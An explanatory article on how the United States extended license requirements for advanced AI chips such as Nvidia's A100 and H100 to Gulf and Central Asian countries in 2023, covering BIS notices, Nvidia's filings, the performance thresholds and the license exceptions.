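# The 2023 Extension of US AI Chip License Requirements to the Middle East and Central Asia

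## US controls on AI chips before the 2023 expansion

In 2023 the United States extended its license requirement for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips from China to more than 40 other countries, including the Gulf monarchies and the Central Asian republics. Companies use these chips, such as the A100 and H100 from the American company Nvidia, to train and run AI models in data centers. At the start of that year a company in Abu Dhabi or Almaty could generally buy either chip without a US license, but by the end of the year it needed one. The expansion built on controls that the United States had placed on China a year earlier, and its stated aim was to stop China from getting the chips, or access to them, through third countries.

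### How US export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers most US controls on civilian goods that also have military uses. These controls are set out in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include a list of sensitive goods called the Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has a code and gives the reasons for control, which determine the countries where a seller needs a license. The entry for advanced AI chips is 3A090, in which the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components.

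A license is permission from the US government that a seller must have before shipping the goods. A license requirement is not a ban, since BIS may grant the license. How restrictive the requirement is depends largely on the presumption officials apply when they review an application. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the facts of the case justify approval, which for most buyers comes close to a ban. Under a presumption of approval, they grant the license unless there is a reason to refuse it.

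Some controls apply to the buyer or the use rather than the goods. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organizations that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy, and a seller needs a license to supply them even with goods that others in the same country can buy freely. Before 2023, an Abu Dhabi company could generally buy an A100 without a license unless it was on the Entity List or was known to be buying for a missile program.

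The EAR also apply to goods after they leave the United States. A reexport is a shipment of an item subject to US rules from one foreign country to another. A dealer in Dubai, for example, needs a US license to send a controlled chip on to Shanghai. Diversion is the movement of a controlled item from its declared buyer or country to one that could not lawfully have received it. The dealer would commit diversion by telling the seller that the chips were for a data center in Dubai and then sending them to Shanghai without a license.

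Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but relies on factories elsewhere. In its report for the quarter that ended in April 2023, it listed Taiwan and Korea among the places where component manufacturing and final assembly were concentrated. The US applies its export controls to chips made abroad through the foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant that is itself such a product or whose major components are. In October 2022, BIS wrote a version of the rule for AI chips that applied if someone knew that the chip, or a product containing it, was going to China.

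### The letters of August 2022

The US government imposed its first controls aimed at AI chips without issuing a public rule. On August 26, 2022, it informed Nvidia that the company needed a license, effective immediately, for any future export of the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China (including Hong Kong) or Russia. The requirement also covered complete systems built around the chips, such as Nvidia's DGX computers. Nvidia told investors about the requirement five days later, in a filing quoted in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, and added that it had no customers in Russia. It had many in China, and Fortune (2022) reported that it could lose up to $400 million in sales. Its American rival AMD said that it could no longer sell its MI250 chip to China but believed that its MI100 was unaffected, according to Tom's Hardware's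 *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market*.

In an order of this kind, called an "is informed" notice, BIS tells a particular company that it needs a license for stated items, destinations or customers, without publishing the notice. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) placed the Nvidia letter under a section of the EAR on military end uses, which lets BIS act when it sees an unacceptable risk that goods will reach military users in any of six countries, including China and Russia. The firm noted that BIS rarely used such letters.

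A notice works quickly but binds only the company that receives it. At a BIS briefing on export controls in October 2022, a questioner pointed out that computer manufacturers, who build servers around the same Nvidia and AMD chips, had received no letters of their own. Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, replied that the agency could not comment on whether specific letters existed. What the public knew about the August notices came from Nvidia and AMD, which had chosen, or felt obliged, to tell their shareholders.

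BIS could also relax a notice privately. Within a day of Nvidia's disclosure, the company announced that the government had authorized the exports it needed to continue developing the H100. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) reported that Nvidia could also support US customers of the A100 until March 2023 and handle orders and logistics for both chips through its Hong Kong facility until September 2023, even though the license requirement covered Hong Kong.

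### The October 2022 rule

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the requirement into a public rule that bound every seller. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3A090 for the chips and entry 4A090 for computers that contain them, so that a seller could not avoid the requirement by shipping the chips inside a server. Both entries took effect on October 21. The same rule also restricted chipmaking equipment.

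BIS justified the controls by arguing that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning and logistics, to improve autonomous systems for tasks such as radar and jamming, and to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones. It also cited surveillance of Chinese citizens. Kendler said that in the most important technologies, the US government would no longer settle for staying somewhat ahead of competitors and would try to keep "as large of a lead as possible."

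BIS applied the control to all of China, rather than only to military buyers, because of what Beijing calls military-civil fusion, a policy of removing the barriers between civilian companies and the armed forces. If a chip sold to a commercial laboratory can move easily to a weapons institute, the declared buyer is a poor guide to the final user, and screening buyers achieves little. The same reasoning might later apply to buyers outside China.

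A chip fell under 3A090 only if it met two thresholds, one of which was for computing power. The exporter multiplied the number of operations the chip could perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on. A result of 4,800 or more met the threshold. A chip that performed 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scored 4,800 (300 × 16), as did one that performed 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8). Multiplying by bit length stopped manufacturers from making a chip look weaker by quoting its speed at one precision instead of another. If a chip had several scores, the highest counted.

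The other threshold was an interconnect speed, the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, of 600 gigabytes per second. This was the total over all the chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, excluding links to working memory. A large AI model does not fit on one processor, so developers spread the work over hundreds or thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. Slow links leave chips idle while they wait for data. According to Fortune (2023), the White House singled out chips with fast links because they are best suited to being networked in data centers and supercomputers.

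For chips that met both tests, the new requirement applied to exports, reexports and transfers to or within China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. Kendler confirmed that Hong Kong counted as China for this purpose. The chips also needed licenses for Iran, Syria and North Korea under older anti-terrorism provisions, and for Russia because sanctions rules already required licenses there for goods on the control list. The new entry did not require a license for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates or Kazakhstan, but BIS asked the public whether "a broader or different scope of control" was warranted.

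The first expansion of the controls added only Macau, the Chinese special administrative region near Hong Kong. In October 2022 Kendler had told exporters that Macau kept its own license requirements, though she advised them to watch for warning signs. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), effective January 17, 2023, applied the controls on China to Macau as well. BIS gave two reasons that concerned chips: Macau is constitutionally part of China, and goods might be diverted from there to the mainland. It cited no case of a chip that had taken that route. The rule extended the AI chip requirement to a second destination because of what might happen to the goods after they arrived, and BIS later made the same argument for the much larger expansion.

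### The A800 and H800

A chip needed a license only if it met both thresholds, so a manufacturer could avoid the requirement by lowering either number. Nvidia lowered the interconnect speed in the A800, a version of the A100 for Chinese customers, which moved data between chips at 400 gigabytes per second. Euronews (2022), carrying a Reuters story, reported that by early November 2022 at least two large Chinese server makers were offering the A800 on their websites, one of them in a product it had previously advertised with the A100. An Nvidia spokesperson said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed it. Programming was relevant because the entry covered chips that could be programmed to reach 600 gigabytes per second as well as chips that already did.

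Nvidia followed in 2023 with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, reported an interconnect speed of 300 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the plug-in card version of the H100. The site expected this to slow the training of large models, but it did not know whether Nvidia had also cut the number of computing cores, and Nvidia declined to discuss other differences. It is therefore hard to judge from the published specifications how much the slower link held back Chinese developers. It would have mattered most for training across very large clusters, and much less for work that fits on a few chips.

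Nvidia's A800 and H800 complied with the law as written, so Chinese companies could legally buy these slightly slower chips until BIS rewrote entry 3A090 in October 2023. During that time, the full-speed A100 and H100 were still on open sale almost everywhere else.

### Resale and offshore data centers

A license requirement tied to one country can be circumvented in two legally distinct ways. One is resale, in which a trader in a third country buys the chips and ships them to China. In early 2023, traders in most of the world could lawfully buy H100s without a US license, but sending them on to China without one was already illegal. US officials had no occasion to examine the first sale, since BIS received no application naming the buyer and the intended use, and it attached no conditions. The October 2022 rule relied instead on what the seller knew, so an exporter who honestly believed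 that the chips would stay in Dubai had not violated it. BIS offered companies a model certificate for passing information about controlled goods down the supply chain, but its use was voluntary, and Kendler reminded them that it did not replace their own checks on customers.

Those checks were difficult because Nvidia often did not deal with the final user. In its report for the quarter to April 2023, Nvidia said that some of the large cloud and internet companies behind the demand for its data center products often bought through several system builders and other intermediaries. It also warned that its products might be resold on an unauthorized "gray market." Nvidia was discussing the difficulty of forecasting demand, not export control, so the passage is not evidence that chips were reaching China, but it does show that the company could lose track of its products after the first sale.

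Chinese companies could also get around the controls without smuggling. A company could rent time on H100s in a Gulf data center, send its data there over the internet and receive a trained model back. The October 2022 requirement did not apply because it covered shipments to or within China, and no chip entered the country. A Chinese company could also have bought chips for its own data center abroad, since the requirement depended on the chips' destination, not the location of the buyer's headquarters. However, the rule tightened restrictions on 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including several national supercomputing centers, and a sale to any of them needed a license wherever the goods went. The rule's separate control on supercomputers covered only machines located in China or bound for it.

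Stricter controls on China would not let the US government review a sale to a third country before a trader could resell the chips, or set terms for who could use them in a data center there. To do either, the government needed to require a license for exports to the third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced this requirement in stages. It sent new notices to Nvidia and AMD in the summer of 2023, and on October 17 it released a general rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on November 17 and used existing EAR country groups to define the countries it covered.

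## How Nvidia and AMD were told, and what they disclosed

The US government notified Nvidia about the Middle East sometime between the start of May and July 30, 2023. The notice required a license for some A100 and H100 products going to certain customers or to regions beyond those already covered. The public learned of it on August 28, when Nvidia mentioned it in a quarterly report. The general rule followed in October and gave companies a month to prepare, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia to comply at once for its most powerful data center chips.

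### How an "is informed" notice works

Section 744.23 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) is one of the sections that allow the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to impose a license requirement by notice. The section's text as of February 2025, given in BIS's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, allows the agency to require a license for a shipment to a particular end user if there is "an unacceptable risk of use in, or diversion to," an activity that the section restricts, such as running a supercomputer in China. Because the test is risk, BIS does not have to show that the buyer has broken a rule or that the seller knows of a plan to resell the goods.

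Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, can give the notice. If it is first given orally, a signed letter must follow within two working days. An exporter could therefore have to hold back a shipment the same day, before receiving anything in writing. The company can then apply for a license or give up the sale.

A published rule is slower and more open than a notice. In the October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security allowed 30 days before most provisions took effect and 60 days for public comment, and it responded to 43 sets of comments on the previous year's rule. A company that receives a notice gets no such delay, and its customers and competitors cannot object because they do not know the notice exists.

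A notice binds only its recipient because the duty comes from having been told. Everyone else is still subject to the published control list. In the summer of 2023, that list required no license to ship an H100 to Riyadh, so a distributor could keep selling H100s there after BIS had told Nvidia to stop and apply for a license. But under section 744.23, even a company that has received no notice must get a license if it knows its goods are going to a restricted use.

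Sellers outside the United States may have faced even fewer restrictions. A notice can cover only items subject to the EAR, and the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the October 2023 rule that a foreign-made product outside the United States is subject to the EAR only if it falls under a foreign direct product rule or exceeds a threshold for US content. Until November 17, 2023, the foreign direct product rule for AI chips applied only to goods bound for China and Macau. Before then, US controls might not have covered a server builder in Taiwan that sold Nvidia machines to a Gulf customer, depending on what was in the machines and whether another provision applied.

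The unequal treatment had already drawn complaints. Nancy Fischer, a trade lawyer at Pillsbury, told a defense industry conference in late September 2023 that BIS was sending these letters increasingly often, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023). She saw them as a way for BIS to act on new technologies ahead of its own rulemaking. A company with a letter might have to stop selling a product while a competitor without one could continue. The Semiconductor Industry Association had objected to the 2022 letters on chips for China, which forced some companies to halt sales before the October 2022 rule was published. For AI chips, the complaint is weaker if BIS told all the main manufacturers at about the same time, which is one reason it matters whether AMD also received a letter.

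Recipients also had little official advice on what to do until BIS issued guidance on July 10, 2024, about a year after the Middle East notices. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Issues Best Practices Guidance for Mitigating Export Diversion Risk* (2024), the guidance applies to universities as well as companies. It also covers several kinds of letter besides "is informed" notices, including "red flag" letters that warn of particular foreign buyers.

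### Why BIS could not discuss the notices

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not announce these notices, and a statute restricts what it can disclose about them. In the October 2023 rule, BIS said it had to withhold certain categories of information unless it found that release was in the national interest, with limited exceptions for requests from the responsible committees of Congress. The restriction was meant to protect confidential business information, such as who was buying what from whom.

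The restriction applies to the agency, so Nvidia could describe its own notice. As a publicly traded company, it also had to keep investors informed of matters important to its business. A privately owned server maker or foreign distributor that received the same letter would usually have no comparable duty, and the public might never hear of the letter.

### The quarterly report of August 28

Nvidia disclosed the new requirement in one sentence of a general passage about export controls. Fox Business' *Biden administration restricting Nvidia’s sales of AI chips* quoted the sentence in full. Nvidia wrote that the government had informed it of an additional requirement for "a subset of A100 and H100 products" going to "certain customers and other regions." It described those destinations as "including some countries" in the Middle East.

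Nvidia said it was told of the requirement during the second quarter of its fiscal year 2024, which ended on July 30, 2023, but gave no exact date. The public therefore learned of it between four weeks and almost four months after Nvidia did. In 2022, Nvidia had taken five days to disclose the license requirement it received that year.

Nvidia did not name the countries or the customers. The word "including" implies that the requirement also covered places outside the Middle East, but the sentence does not show whether the Central Asian republics were among them. "A subset" is also ambiguous. It could mean particular versions of the two chips, which Nvidia sold both as plug-in cards and in complete systems, or particular shipments of any version. A data center operator in Abu Dhabi could not have told from this disclosure whether its order needed a license.

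Nvidia did not give a reason either. A year earlier, it had passed on the government's explanation that the controls addressed the risk of military use in China, or of diversion to it. This time, South China Morning Post's *Nvidia's AI chips hit with new curbs for export* noted that it was not immediately clear what risk exports to the Middle East posed. In October, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained the general rule, but not the summer notices. It wanted to obstruct diversion through third countries, "particularly those with AI commercial and research ties to the PRC," and it cited reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centers abroad. The same concern probably prompted the summer notices, since they had covered the same two chips and some of the same region a few months earlier.

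The legal basis is harder to infer. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler had traced the August 2022 letter to the EAR section on military end uses. Both that section and section 744.23 let BIS act on a risk that goods will end up in China, so either might have supported a license requirement for the Gulf. Section 744.23, at least in its later wording, concerns shipments to "a certain end-user," which fits Nvidia's phrase "certain customers" better than its phrase "other regions."

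Nvidia told the press that the Middle East requirement "doesn't affect a meaningful portion of our revenue" and that it was working with the government on the matter. In a separate statement, which Fox Business quoted at length, Nvidia said that additional restrictions, "if adopted," would have no "immediate material impact" on its results. It was referring to controls that the government had not yet imposed. Inquirer Business' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia and AMD* (2023), carrying a Reuters story, applied those words to the Middle East restrictions, which made their financial effect look more settled than it was.

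### AMD's letter and the government's reply

The public evidence about AMD is thinner and rests on one anonymous source. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that AMD had also received an "informed letter" with similar restrictions and that it would have no material effect on revenue, as Inquirer Business reported. The story did not say which AMD chips or countries the letter covered, or when it arrived. In 2022, by contrast, AMD itself said which of its chips it could no longer sell to China. A letter to AMD is plausible, because a requirement for Nvidia alone would have left Gulf buyers free to order from its closest American rival.

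The Commerce Department did not immediately answer Reuters. A BIS spokesperson later told Fox Business that "the administration has not blocked chip sales to the Middle East" and that the law prevented the agency from confirming or denying actions involving specific companies. This was consistent with Nvidia's disclosure, since a license requirement is not a ban. The spokesperson did not say whether a license requirement existed or how officials would treat applications. BIS did not publish a policy on how it would treat them until October.

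Nvidia's quarterly report is therefore the best public evidence of the summer notices. It is good evidence that they existed, because a listed company can face legal action for misleading its investors and so has a strong reason not to invent or misdescribe a government order. But investors mainly needed to know whether the order threatened sales. Nvidia could tell them that without publishing the letter or naming any country, so its summary may omit some of the order's terms. A company that expected to lose very little might reasonably have said nothing, so silence from other chip companies or server makers doesn't show that BIS had not written to them. Nvidia's sentence also doesn't show whether the company applied for any licenses that summer, or what happened if it did.

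### The filing of October 17

Nvidia disclosed much more once the rule was public. On October 17, the day BIS released it, Nvidia (2023) filed a current report, the form that US companies use to announce significant events between their regular reports. It told investors that the rule imposed new license requirements for exports to China and to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The groups are EAR lists of countries that raise national security concerns, raise missile technology concerns or are under a US arms embargo, respectively. Nvidia named Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam as examples. It added that the requirement did not apply to Israel, which is also on a US list of partner countries.

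The products Nvidia named were the A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S and RTX 4090, but it said the list was not complete. The requirement also covered systems built around the chips, such as Nvidia's DGX and HGX computers, and future products that exceeded the rule's performance thresholds. Two months earlier, Nvidia had mentioned only the A100 and H100. The A800 and H800, which it had designed to stay under the 2022 thresholds, now needed licenses too.

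Nvidia also reported a license requirement for buyers that had their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in China or another country in group D:5. It warned that the new requirements might delay product development, make it harder to support existing customers and force it to move some operations out of the countries concerned. Nvidia said that it might apply for licenses on customers' behalf but could not be sure that the government would grant them or decide promptly. It still expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results, because worldwide demand for its products was so strong.

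Unlike the August sentence, all of this could be checked against a published text. An exporter could look up Kazakhstan in the country groups without relying on Nvidia's choice of examples. Nvidia did not disclose in the filing what the summer notices had covered, including whether Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had been among the "some countries" of August. It also did not say whether the new rule replaced the earlier requirement or added to it.

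### The order of October 23

Six days later the government brought the date forward for some of Nvidia's products. Nvidia said in an October 24 filing that the government had told it the day before that the requirements were "effective immediately" for these products. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'*, they were products with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more that were designed or marketed for data centers. TPP is the 2023 rule's version of the computing-power score used in 2022. Nvidia listed the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S as affected.

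Two products from the October 17 list, the RTX 4090 and the L40, were missing. The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for gaming computers, so the data center condition excluded it. The L40 is a data center card, but its TPP was presumably too low. Nvidia had until November 17 for both.

This order looked like an "is informed" notice. The government gave it to a named company, it took effect immediately, and a BIS spokesperson declined to comment on it. The order came before the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published the rule on October 25. Export Compliance Daily compared it to letters BIS sent in 2022, which also imposed requirements on particular companies before the rest of the industry.

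Nvidia gave no reason for the change and declined to add anything when asked by Fox Business (*Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*). One possible reason is that a month's warning gave buyers a month to stock up. The Bureau of Industry and Security had used this argument in the rule itself to defend the quick start of the 2022 controls, writing that a six-month delay would have let buyers in China acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. Fortune (2023) later cited a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia had been pushing to deliver some orders meant for 2024 before the rule took effect in mid-November. If officials knew of such plans, they had a motive to act, but neither report shows that they acted for this reason.

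It is also uncertain whether the order covered the Gulf and Central Asia or only China. Much of the press described it as a measure on China. Tom's Hardware's *US Govt Speeds Up Export Restrictions for Nvidia's GPUs* reported that Nvidia could no longer ship the five products to China, and Fox Business also described the order as speeding up controls on China. Nvidia's statement, as both outlets quoted it, described a restriction by product but not by country. The company said that the rule's requirements were now in effect, and those requirements applied to all the new destinations.

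From October 23, Nvidia therefore probably needed a license to ship an H100 to Riyadh or Almaty as well as to Shanghai. This is an inference from the company's summary, because the government did not publish the order. The China framing may only reflect where most of the affected sales were. The order may have changed little for any Middle Eastern customers covered by the summer notice, since Nvidia already needed a license to supply them with some A100s and H100s.

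Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Third Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results*, dated November 21, stated that the new requirements took effect in the fourth quarter of the fiscal year, and again described them as covering China and groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. That timing fits November 17, the general date for exporters, but leaves out the earlier start for Nvidia's five data center products. The requirements took effect for those products on October 23, before Nvidia's third quarter ended on October 29.

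It is unknown whether any other company faced the same timetable. AMD did not immediately respond when Reuters (2023) asked about the accelerated date, and the Commerce Department declined to comment. Intel, which had begun selling its Gaudi 2 AI chip in China that July, said only that it was reviewing the regulations and assessing their impact. Companies that had received no notice could keep shipping under the old rules for another three and a half weeks.

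The published rule took effect on November 17. From then on, a supplier selling a covered chip to a Gulf or Central Asian buyer needed a license or had to qualify for an exception, whether or not BIS had written to it. The foreign direct product rule for AI chips also began to apply to the new destinations that day, which brought in sellers in Taiwan and elsewhere who might previously have been outside US control.

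## Which chips needed a license

Under the October 2023 rule, a chip's treatment depended on its computing power, its computing power per square millimeter of silicon, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centers. A seller needed a license to ship an H100 to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) or Kazakhstan, but could generally ship the same customer an L40, a slower data center card, or an RTX 4090, a gaming card, without one, even though Nvidia had listed both as covered by the rule.

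### Total processing performance

The 2022 score multiplied a chip's operations per second by their length in bits, but the 2022 rule did not define an operation. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that the industry had no consistent definition either, and the agency agreed that the calculation was ambiguous. Its replacement, total processing performance (TPP), counts only multiply-accumulate steps, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Neural networks consist largely of such steps. The formula is:

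TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps the chip can perform per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because manufacturers conventionally count each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Data sheets normally include this doubling, so an exporter can usually just multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. The A100's advertised speed is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992.

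Under the rule's technical notes, the bit length is the length of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. The speed is the theoretical peak, which BIS assumes to be the highest figure the manufacturer claims. If a chip contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores.

The notes also exclude gains from sparsity, a technique in which a chip skips some multiplications by zero. Nvidia often advertises a speed with sparsity that is twice the ordinary, or "dense," speed. The L40's 16-bit speed is 362 trillion operations per second with sparsity and 181 trillion without. The rule requires the dense speed, which gives a TPP of 2,896. The speed with sparsity would give a TPP of 5,792 and put the card in the most tightly controlled tier.

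### Why BIS replaced interconnect speed with density

In 2022, a powerful chip needed a license only if it also exchanged data quickly with other chips, and Nvidia had slowed the interconnects in its A800 and H800 to stay outside the control. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that chips below the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability." *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), the press release for the new rule, also cites public comments and recent technological developments as reasons for dropping interconnect speed. In the rule itself, BIS told one commenter that it was retaining the interconnect-speed parameter, but the entry it published does not include it.

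Dropping the link test also affected chips that Nvidia had not made for China. The L40S has a TPP of 5,864, well above the 2022 threshold for computing power, but it exchanges data with other chips through an ordinary expansion slot at 64 gigabytes per second, far below the old limit of 600.

With only a TPP threshold, a buyer could have replaced one controlled chip with several smaller ones. BIS added performance density to prevent this:

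Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area covers all logic dies made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon's surface instead of lying flat. These transistors are typically found in manufacturing processes of 16 nanometers or below, according to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. CSET also reports that Kendler clarified in November 2023 that exporters should count the whole logic die, including its built-in cache memory, but not separate stacks of memory packaged beside it. Otherwise a manufacturer could have lowered a chip's calculated density by adding memory.

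The A100's die measures 826 square millimeters, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.04. If a manufacturer cut the design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, and two of them would offer the same nominal computing power as an A100. But each half would still fall in the rule's top tier, which includes any data center chip with a density of at least 5.92 and a TPP of at least 1,600, because halving the area as well would leave the density at 6.04. Quarter-size chips, with a TPP of 1,248 each, would fall below the 1,600 minimum. The density test therefore limited this workaround but didn't eliminate it, though a buyer would have had to connect and coordinate many tiny chips.

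Density also let BIS control weaker chips without also restricting old ones. CSET thinks officials probably wanted to lower the TPP threshold to 1,600 but found that this alone would also cover discontinued data center products and gaming cards. Newer designs and manufacturing processes generally fit more computing power into the same area, so density roughly measures how modern a chip is. Nvidia's V100, launched in 2017, has a TPP of 2,000 (125 × 16) and a die area of 815 square millimeters. Its density is therefore about 2.5, which is too low for either tier at that TPP.

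### The two tiers

Entry 3A090.a covers the most powerful chips, which BIS considered the greatest concern. Entry 3A090.b covers weaker ones that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large AI systems. A chip belongs to a tier if it meets both conditions in any one row:

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
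| 3A090.b | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

The entry applies to other companies' chips as well as Nvidia's. It covers graphics processors, other AI accelerators such as Google's tensor processing units, and programmable chips that reach the thresholds. A manufacturer cannot avoid the thresholds by splitting the work among several small dies in one package, or among several packages on one circuit board. According to CSET, exporters have to calculate both figures for the highest level of integration, up to and including the board.

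The results below use Nvidia's published figures for dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, and die area. The die areas are 826 square millimeters for the A100, 814 for the H100 and 608.5 for the other three, which share a chip design.

| Chip | Speed × bits | TPP | Density | For data centers? | Entry | Shipment to the UAE or Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Yes | 3A090.a | License needed |
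| H100 | 989 × 16 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Yes | 3A090.a | License needed |
| L40S | 733 × 8 | 5,864 | 9.6 | Yes | 3A090.a | License needed |
| L40 | 181 × 16 | 2,896 | 4.8 | Yes | 3A090.b | Exception available, no notice |
| RTX 4090 | 330.3 × 16 | 5,285 | 8.7 | No | 3A090.a | Exception available, no notice |

The H100 figure is for the fastest version, a module that plugs into Nvidia's own server boards. The version sold as a plug-in card runs at 756 trillion operations per second and has a TPP of 12,096, which puts it in the same tier. Nvidia publishes two 16-bit speeds for the RTX 4090, and the rule uses the higher one. The speed depends on how precisely the chip keeps its running totals, and the higher speed is twice the lower.

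The L40's TPP also explains its absence from the government's order of October 23, which applied only from 4,800 upward.

### Gaming and other consumer chips

Modern gaming cards are dense enough to meet the thresholds. Nvidia's RTX 4080 has a TPP of about 3,120 and a density of about 8.2, which would put it in 3A090.a if not for a note to the entry. The note entirely excludes any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker did not design or market for data centers. BIS wrote that it wanted to keep the expanded thresholds from covering more and more consumer products over time.

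The exclusion did not cover the RTX 4090 because its TPP is above 4,800. The chip remained controlled but could be exported under the license exception. In the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security described the lighter control on a small number of high-end gaming chips as a way to see where shipments were going and prevent misuse.

CSET says officials and companies' lawyers decide whether a chip is a data center product by considering its features, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and how the maker describes it in data sheets and press releases. The customer's planned use does not affect the classification. The L40S and RTX 4090 use the same chip design and have similar scores, but only the L40S needed a license for the UAE, because Nvidia sells it for servers and the RTX 4090 for gaming computers.

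This left Gulf and Central Asian buyers a partial substitute. Three RTX 4090s match one H100 in TPP, but they are much worse for training large models because each has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 80 and lacks the H100's fast links to other chips. Neither difference affects TPP, and after October 2023 neither affected a chip's tier.

### Servers and the ".z" entries

Data center operators usually buy chips already installed in servers. Entry 4A090.a applied the license requirement to any computer or electronic assembly containing at least one chip that met the 3A090.a thresholds. A commenter had asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to exempt civilian machines with a single controlled chip unless someone had installed the chip to evade the rules. BIS refused, citing the risk of circumvention.

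The agency explained that 4A090 applied to general-purpose computers, so specialized equipment such as a network router or a DNA-sequencing machine would not fall under it merely because of the chip inside.

Some products were already classified under other entries, for example because they used encryption. The 2022 rule covered these with a catch-all reference to anything elsewhere on the control list that matched the performance of 3A090 or 4A090. Companies complained that their compliance systems could not handle products that in effect had two classifications. BIS replaced the catch-all with a paragraph ending in ".z" in each of nine existing entries. A server controlled for its encryption under 5A002 moved to 5A002.z if it also met the AI chip limits. A seller could then identify the product by one code, and customs data would show that it contained a controlled chip.

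On April 4, 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security corrected two drafting errors. It had accidentally left out 4A090.b, the paragraph for computers containing 3A090.b chips such as the L40. This omission would have made little difference to Gulf buyers, since computers with lower-tier chips could generally use the license exception anyway. The bureau had also removed older controls from products that moved into the .z paragraphs. Some powerful computers had needed a license for every country except Canada, but those with an advanced AI chip now needed one only for the countries covered by the chip rule. The correction restored the older requirements.

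### License Exception NAC and its successor

A license exception lets a seller ship an item without the license it would otherwise need, if the shipment meets certain conditions. The October 2023 rule created License Exception Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) for 3A090.b chips and for 3A090.a chips not designed or marketed for data centers. Computers containing these chips could also qualify.

For China and other countries under a US arms embargo, the seller had to notify BIS before exporting. Officials then had 25 days to decide whether the shipment could go ahead under the exception or needed a license. A seller shipping to the UAE or Kazakhstan did not have to give notice, but it needed a written purchase order, except for commercial samples, and had to check that no separate restriction applied to the buyer or the intended use. A company in Almaty could therefore order L40 servers much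 as before, but its supplier needed a license to send it even one H100.

The original exception excluded military buyers and military uses in all of these countries, so an Emirati company could receive RTX 4090s under it but the Emirati armed forces could not. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security said this exclusion covered more countries than the existing rules on military buyers. In April 2024, the bureau deleted the exclusion as redundant, saying the exception already could not override license requirements based on the buyer or the use. That reason is hard to reconcile with the bureau's 2023 statement. If the exclusion did cover more countries, deleting it may have opened the exception to some military buyers in places where no other rule required a license.

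The April 2024 rule also split NAC in two. NAC still applied to shipments that required notice, while a new exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), applied to shipments to the UAE, Kazakhstan and the other newly covered countries outside the arms-embargo group. For most buyers in those countries, the split changed only the name of the exception.

The foreign offices of Chinese companies were the exception. CSET had read the October 2023 text as allowing a seller to ship an RTX 4090 without a license to a subsidiary of Baidu, the Chinese internet company, in Vietnam, and CSET did not mention a notice requirement. The April rule applied NAC to companies with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent, wherever they were located. From then on, shipping the same card to a Chinese company's office in Dubai required 25 days' notice.

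According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)* (2024), a notice must include the item's TPP, its performance density and documents showing how the maker designed and marketed it. One notice can cover repeated shipments of the same item to the same user, up to the total quantity and value stated in the notice. The 25-day period pauses during a government funding lapse, a catastrophic event or a computer failure lasting several days.

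### The same thresholds in 2025 and 2026

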